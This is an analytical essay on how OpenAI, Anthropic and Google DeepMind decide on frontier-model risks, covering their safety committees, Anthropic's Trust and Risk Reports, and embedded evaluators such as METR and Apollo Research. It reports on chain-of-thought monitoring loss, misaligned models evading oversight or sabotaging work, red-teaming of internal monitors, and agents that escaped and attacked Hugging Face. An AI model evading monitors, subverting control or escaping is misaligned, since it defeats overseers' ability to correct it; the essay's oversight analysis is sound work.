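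The request about monitoring raises the question of whether a better product is worth a loss of monitoring, which the committees should probably answer themselves. Many of OpenAI's safeguards rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak and colleagues mention in passing that Korbak had investigated a drop in how well people could monitor this reasoning in Astra-class models. Not For Private Gain had earlier repeated a rumour that OpenAI accepted such a drop in Astra in exchange for a smarter and cheaper model. The rumour may be wrong about the reason. But if a company does face that trade, its engineers can estimate how much monitoring it would lose and how that would change the risk, and someone then has to decide whether to accept it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive decides and the SSC can object.

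### The councils that advise on society

OpenAI deliberately handles most effects on society outside this system. A capability qualifies for full tracking under the 2025 framework only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes harms that nobody knows how to measure, and slow harms that can be remedied. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The 2026 framework brings back part of the subject as harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and does not define risk tiers for it as it does for the other categories.

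In October 2025, OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The members were mostly psychologists, doctors and researchers who study how technology affects mental health, especially in young people. They included Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford. The council advises OpenAI on what healthy use of AI looks like and on how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive situations. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

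The SAG and the SSC lack members with this kind of expertise. A child psychologist may see that a chatbot that passes every test for dangerous knowledge could still be bad for a lonely fourteen-year-old. But the council can only advise, and OpenAI chose its first members.

The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others. Not For Private Gain rates the company as partially compliant, noting that it has taken a number of steps to protect minors but that Florida's attorney general is suing over whether those steps are adequate. Regulators and courts can therefore press OpenAI on teenagers' safety in ways its own experts on teenagers cannot.

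Other councils have narrower or less visible roles. In December 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes it as an advisory group working closely with the company's teams. Despite its name, it resembles a technical panel more than an ethics board. The three dismissed employees counted the Mission Advisory Council among the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. Neither of the company's two frameworks mentions that council, so any influence it has on a release must come through some other route.

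Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The SAG can estimate the added risk, but whether another company's carelessness justifies imposing that risk on other people is an ethical question. Under the procedure, the chief executive decides it without consulting any of the councils.

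## Anthropic: company officers, an outside trust and resident evaluators

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether a catastrophic risk is worth taking. The RSO is an employee who runs the company's safety framework. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, usually hear of the officers' decision afterwards. Since August 2026, staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, have worked inside Anthropic and published some of what they found.

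### How Anthropic approves a risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is a voluntary framework that covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. It sets thresholds for four dangers. First, a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Second, it could help a well-funded team design new ones. Third, a misaligned model that people rely on heavily could sabotage their work. Fourth, AI could speed up research, especially on AI itself, so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly.

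Anthropic's main document is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and its riskier internal ones, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers one model at a time. Company experts estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, for each danger and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Other staff criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts it trusts for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release based on it, so the same two people approve both the risk estimate and the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. They send the report, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Trust only after making these decisions.

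The policy doesn't say what happens if the two officers disagree. The RSO is an employee, so the chief executive would presumably prevail. The first two RSOs, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic, which gave them more standing than an ordinary compliance officer but also a large personal stake in the company's success.

The RSO also approves development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, handles complaints about breaches and interprets the policy where it is unclear. This is a lot for one person, who can both approve a release and decide what the rule on releases means. Staff can complain anonymously to an executive who does not report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO must reach at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report (until July, all staff with regular clearance did), so a misleading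 one would have many potential critics. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic can release models between Risk Reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The next Risk Report also covers internal deployments since the previous report. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust votes on any of these steps.

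| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals | Review first | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Act for the company, which selects them | Consulted | Must approve |

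### The argument from other companies' risks

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

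Anthropic could therefore conclude that AI poses a high risk to the world and continue anyway, because its own models add little to a risk that already exists. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes the benefit that the company can tell the public the industry's risk is unacceptable even while it proceeds.

But every company can use the same argument. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe (the figures are invented). Together they create a risk of about 9.6%. If one of them stops, the risk falls only to about 7.8%, so each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little. If all five reason this way, the risk stays at 9.6%. Whether a company may add to a danger because others would create most of it anyway is an ethical question, and Anthropic sensibly requires outside consent for this decision and no other.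 At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the nearest equivalent decision.

The Trust gets a vote only when the comparison with rivals "plays a major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't say who judges that. In practice, the two officers who approve the report will probably decide. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the comparison and the Trust doesn't get a vote. A poorly supported finding of low risk would therefore mislead readers and also deprive the Trust of its vote.

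Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on what its competitors are doing. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will at least match those measures before going ahead. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

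### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The first five included Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, who runs the development charity Evidence Action; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

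Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. Management therefore can't drop a difficult trustee by declining to reappoint them, which OpenAI's management can do with members of its Safety Advisory Group.

The Trust's main power comes from a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it can elect rises in stages, and in 2023 Anthropic said that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Its choices have included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both have experience running large technology companies, but neither became known for work in ethics or AI safety.

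This power affects individual models only indirectly. Trustees elect directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and the RSO make decisions about models. A trustee alarmed by a planned release would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace them, and the model would probably be on sale before either happened. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the Trust can't simply tell them how to vote. The structure is better suited to slower problems, such as growing neglect of the company's stated mission.

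A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this in 2023 as a failsafe for an experimental structure and did not say how large the supermajority must be. A failsafe is reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could use their powers badly and nobody else could remove them. But stockholders, whose interests the Trust is supposed to balance, could also agree among themselves to weaken the Trust. How likely that is depends on the required majority and on how much voting stock the founders hold.

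The Trust gained more practical powers in April 2026. According to the policy's update page, it can request an outside review of any Risk Report, it approves the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). This is probably the most useful change so far for day-to-day oversight, because trustees can now check management's briefings against a second opinion from someone management didn't pick alone.

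The Trust can also make a review compulsory in one situation. Anthropic must commission one if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Trust, the board, the chief executive or the RSO can each decide that the redactions remove such information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

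### Outside reviews of the Risk Reports

Most outsiders can judge a company's safety process only by what it has written down. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, including Anthropic, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process, including oversight. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores don't show whether a company follows its own rules, and they go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did when it rewrote its framework two months later.

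METR has gone further by reading the private versions of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in the February report that Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of people using the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

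Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate case on misalignment, set out in eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without anyone noticing. Later claims are that severe, general misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

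Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

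This agreement is much less reassuring than a headline about low risk would imply. The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous gets weaker with each better model, and Anthropic releases better models several times a year. If the safeguards and training are not yet enough to show that a model is safe, Anthropic will need new evidence before its models become capable enough to be dangerous.

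Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could miss whatever the company's experts had missed or left out. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says Anthropic's feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change any conclusions.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

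An embedded assessor works inside an AI company, with access close to that of its staff, but is employed by an outside evaluator. In September 2026, after AI agents escaped that summer, the heads of several AI companies promised to admit embedded assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun receiving this access.

Six METR employees have company laptops and desks, can use internal tools, and have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier reviews, because the METR employees can read internal discussions and ask engineers what went wrong instead of depending on the company's summary.

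The publication terms are also better. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company builds its models. METR can publicly describe a redaction and say whether it was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

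Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas Anthropic does not need METR's approval for anything it does. METR can report that a model is dangerous, but the chief executive and the RSO still decide whether to release it.

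METR's *Updates* (2026) reported in August that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk displeasing an AI company. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish than it gives METR. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

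The first large product of METR's work inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

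METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main estimate was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

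One way to cross the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated AI research is for progress to run at double the rate expected without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. METR's baseline differs somewhat from the policy's, but an estimate of 1.9 is close enough to double that the exact definition matters.

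Anthropic revised that definition on 8 July. Under the new wording, a steady overall pace doesn't count even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company says it wants to catch the start of runaway improvement, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect. That is fair, but the timing is awkward. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the estimate, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

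Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason when the subject is speeding up AI research. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

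For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader range than the categories it described in October. METR began the work two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower categories change what Anthropic redacts.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are more limited. Each assessor has a defined subject and receives what OpenAI thinks that subject requires.

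Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

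METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He considers all four good choices but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

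Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. That restriction would cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce takes no payment and can say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

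The rules on talking to employees may matter even more. If someone who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

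The events of the summer support Von Arx's criticism. An assessor would be much more likely to hear about something like the agents' puzzling messages from May over lunch or in a chat channel than to find it in a file requested in advance.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions. The committee's part-time directors will therefore have at least one detailed account of the company's tests that management didn't write, which OpenAI's oversight badly needed.

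Narrow access can also be productive. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Because the two companies increasingly rely on the same evaluator, anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

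None of the assessors can stop a release at either company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The assessors' influence comes mainly through publicity, which can have some effect. According to NPR, METR's November report on Anthropic added to concern about AI that builds better AI, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation of the practice.

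### Who judges the effects on society

All of these evaluators work on technical questions. Anthropic's policy leaves concerns other than catastrophe to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Anthropic's policy gives the societal impacts researchers no part in approving a Risk Report or a release. If they found that a new model makes lonely people lonelier, they would have to persuade the company's leaders to act.

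The policy would also do little to protect the small hospital that patches its software slowly. Cyberattacks are not among the four dangers with thresholds, and a few extra break-ins would not be a catastrophe under Anthropic's definition. The company does restrict models because of such risks, but outside the procedure that involves the Trust.

The Trust is the nearest thing Anthropic has to an ethics board. It is meant to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders', and some of its first members came from public policy and charity work. But Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to proceed only when it justifies a catastrophic risk by pointing to its rivals. The Trust can request a second opinion on whether Claude would help someone build a biological weapon, but the policy gives it no similar right to request an inquiry into Claude's effect on translators' jobs.

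Anthropic could give an ethics board a vote on releases without rewriting its charter, because the company's board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust. Under the current rules, though, the chief executive and the RSO would have to propose the change, and they would be giving up part of their own authority.

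## Google and DeepMind: internal review councils and closed external panels

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Since then the two have set up three outside bodies to advise on their work or oversee it, and none is known to still exist. Committees of Google's own staff, executives and directors now do this advising and oversight, and one of the committees approves new models.

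### The DeepMind ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the press reported that Google had agreed to an unusual condition requested by DeepMind's founders, that an ethics board oversee how Google used their technology. Neither company ever announced the board's members. Journalists asked for years, but DeepMind would say only that the board existed.

In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* described the contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. By its account, if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, the board would control it. That would be a much stronger right than Google has given any outside body since, but it left the board with little to do in the meantime because AGI did not yet exist.

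The New York Times later reported that the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The outsiders there included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. By December Musk had co-founded OpenAI to compete with Google, and Hoffman was one of its backers. The outsiders do not appear to have met again.

DeepMind's leaders also spent several years negotiating for a legal structure that would make the laboratory more independent. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google ended those talks in 2021, and a board of mostly senior Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

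The secrecy makes the board almost impossible to judge. It may have had real influence in private, but members whose names are not public cannot embarrass a company by resigning, which is often the only pressure an outside board can apply.

### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind's next attempt was far more open. In 2016 it launched a health division, whose main product, Streams, alerted hospital doctors to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records for testing Streams. DeepMind invited a panel of outsiders, the Independent Reviewers, to examine the division's work and report on it every year.

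Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel. The other members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service; Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist; and Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor. They took no pay at first. They had a budget of about £50,000 a year to commission their own investigations, and they could publish what they found.

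The reviewers' first report came out in July 2017, the same week Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records. The report criticised DeepMind for signing a vague early agreement with the hospitals and for involving patients and the public too late. A security firm that the reviewers hired to attack DeepMind's systems found only minor weaknesses.

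In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain how it meant to make money from health care and how it would operate independently of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also worried that hospitals could become so dependent on DeepMind's software that the company would gain monopoly power over them.

Five months later Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. DeepMind disbanded the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British operation was unlikely to suit a global one.

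The reviewers were independent in most respects. They had their own budget and the right to publish, and they used both to criticise their host. But they had no power over decisions, and the decision that ended the panel concerned an issue they had just raised, DeepMind's distance from Google. DeepMind's explanation may have been sincere, since a panel of mostly British experts would have been an odd choice to oversee hospital software in the United States. But Google could have widened the panel's membership, and it didn't replace the panel with a similar one.

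### The 2019 external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a company-wide Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI Principles, the company's published ethical rules for AI. Google gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. The council could advise Google but not overrule it. Google planned to publish a summary of the council's discussions.

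Several members were clearly qualified. Luciano Floridi is a philosopher of information, Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics, and Alessandro Acquisti is an economist who studies privacy. William Burns had been US deputy secretary of state. The controversy was over two other members. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and had opposed legal protections for transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google employees had protested against their employer's work on military drones less than a year earlier.

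Acquisti withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition demanding James's removal, arguing that her views on transgender people and immigrants disqualified her from advising on technology that could harm both groups. Floridi stayed on but called her appointment a grave error. Google presumably wanted the council to have a range of political views, a reasonable aim for a body that advises on effects on society, but its staff took James's appointment to mean that Google wanted ethical advice from someone who opposed their colleagues' rights.

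On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had met. The company said it was going "back to the drawing board" and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Google could probably have avoided much of the dispute over the council's membership by asking its employees about the candidates beforehand or letting an outside institution choose them. The members also had no process for settling the dispute themselves, so it went straight to Google's management, which could end it most easily by closing the council.

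### The AlphaFold review

While external panels opened and closed, DeepMind built up an internal Institutional Review Committee, in which senior staff from research, ethics, safety, security and policy considered projects before publication or release. The best-documented case is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists need these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs, and determining one in a laboratory can take months or years.

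The committee had to decide how widely to share AlphaFold. Someone might use protein structures to design a toxin, researchers might rely on wrong predictions, and rich laboratories might gain far more than poor ones. DeepMind says it consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The biosecurity advice was broadly reassuring, because a protein's shape is only a small part of what someone would need to make a weapon. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, with a confidence score for each prediction. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million structures.

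A single committee therefore both estimated the risk and judged whether it was acceptable, with outside help on each. This seems to have worked well, but AlphaFold was an easy case because almost everyone consulted favoured the release and DeepMind gave up little revenue by making it free.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts about it, and in May 2024 offered it only through a website with daily limits and a ban on commercial use. Scientists complained that they couldn't check or build on the work, and DeepMind released the code to academics that November. DeepMind may have restricted access to prevent misuse, to protect the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which had helped develop the system and hoped to make money from it, or both. When the reviewing committee is internal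 and its reasoning stays private, outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

### The councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, which predates a reorganisation in the summer of 2026, describes two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, and is apparently the successor to the committee that reviewed AlphaFold. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired it. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems.

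Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is the nearest thing Google has to an ethics board, though its members are insiders and it advises research and product teams. Google can also change the AI Principles, the standard the council applies. In February 2025 it rewrote them and dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes two more bodies. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on the long-term benefits and risks of AGI. Despite its senior membership, the council doesn't rule on individual models. It covers subjects from technical safety to sharing the benefits widely, so it does part of the work of both a technical committee and an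 ethics board.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework triggers a review

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets out when a model needs a formal review for severe risks. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined category for misaligned models and AI that speeds up AI research. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts five Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

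| Event | What Google does |
|---|---|
| A new frontier model is about to go outside the company for the first time | Tests it against the thresholds |
| A later version of the model is ready | Tests it again if it is clearly more capable and the old case for its safety may no longer hold |
| A model crosses an alert threshold, set slightly below a critical level | Works out how close the model is and draws up a response plan, or moves the alert threshold if the danger still looks distant |
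| A model reaches a tracked level | Develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, which a governance body must find acceptable before release |
| A model reaches a critical level | Does the same, with a safety case in support |

Google can skip the first test for a small private release, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the governance body finds the risk acceptable.

Google does not say which body that is. The framework refers throughout to "the appropriate governance function", and its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but no council, member or voting rule. Version 2.0, from February 2025, listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council as bodies that might approve a response plan. The Launch Review forum probably decides on most releases today, since Google describes it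 as the body that approves them, but the framework doesn't confirm this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section "thin" and notes the reliance on internal judgement.

The vagueness matters most where the decision is partly ethical. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so its own release adds little danger. Anthropic needs its Trust's consent to rely heavily on such an argument, and OpenAI must disclose publicly when it uses one. Google's framework requires neither such consent nor disclosure, and the same unnamed body decides whether to accept the argument.

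The rules are also looser for internal use. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google must get its safeguards approved before it releases a model externally, but not before its own staff use it. For misalignment and automated research, it also needs approval for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security systems, but not for further development. Models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that these exemptions leave a real gap.

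Google's framework sets a critical level for cyberattacks but no tracked level, so a model that causes a few extra break-ins at small hospitals could fall below every threshold. Google would then treat the model's risk as acceptable. Someone could still object under the AI Principles, but protecting the hospitals' interests would depend on an advisory council of Google employees.

### What is known of the results

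Google hasn't published a list of models that its councils delayed or refused, so outsiders have to judge the councils by the models Google releases. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, without publishing the safety report it had promised governments for such models. Google also wouldn't say whether it had given the model to British or American government testers. Either no council had the job of checking that the report was ready, or one did and let the release go ahead.

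Google did better with Gemini 3 later that year. It published its reasons for judging the model safe under the framework, gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access, and had outside testers, including Apollo Research, assess the model.

On 30 September 2026, Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a restricted group, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether a council insisted on the delay or managers planned a staged launch from the beginning.

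### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

Google has repeatedly moved the staff whose evidence its review committees depend on. Until early 2024, a small group called Responsible Innovation reviewed projects against the AI Principles from within the global affairs division, which handles policy and government relations. By that January, according to a report summarised by OODA Loop, the group had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. *Building for our AI future*, published by Google in April 2024, announced that the company was moving other responsibility teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models.

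Google reversed direction in August 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. They study how chatbots affect users psychologically and assess whether models could help someone make weapons, so the move affects the evidence for both kinds of committee. Some of them feared losing their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers. King, who leads the team, replied that its remit, access, computing power and headcount would stay the same and that it would keep publishing research, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence.

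A decent argument for the move is that reviewers who don't report to the head of the laboratory have less reason to fear delaying its products. Banks separate risk staff from traders for the same reason. But global affairs is a strange place to put the reviewers. Its job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe, so a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon would embarrass its lobbyists at least as much as the laboratory's engineers.

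DeepMind was also becoming somewhat less separate from Google at the same time. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had helped negotiate the 2014 sale, stepped down as chief executive that month to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lack of a new chief executive meant the laboratory was being partly absorbed into Google. Some other employees had a similar impression, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

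### Two explanations

One explanation for this history is that Google designed its external panels badly, choosing outsiders carelessly and giving them no power, and then found the panels more trouble than they were worth. The other is that Google wants control, so it keeps the bodies whose members and powers it can change at will and closes the rest.

| Body | Members | What it could stop | What became of it |
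|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | Never announced | Reportedly, Google's control of any AGI | No known meeting of the outsiders after 2015 |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | Outsiders whom DeepMind invited | Nothing, but could publish | Ended after two annual reports |
| 2019 external council | Outsiders whom Google invited | Nothing | Closed after nine days |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Insiders | Nothing on its own; advises | Long-standing |
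| AGI Futures Council | Google managers and Alphabet directors | Nothing; recommends | In place in February 2026 |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind's internal forum | Model releases | In place in February 2026 |

Bad design explains the closure of the 2019 council well. Google closed the council before it could give any unwelcome advice, so the closure can't have been punishment for its advice. The 2015 meeting is also consistent with bad design, since the board included the future founder of a competitor, a conflict of interest that any company would want to end.

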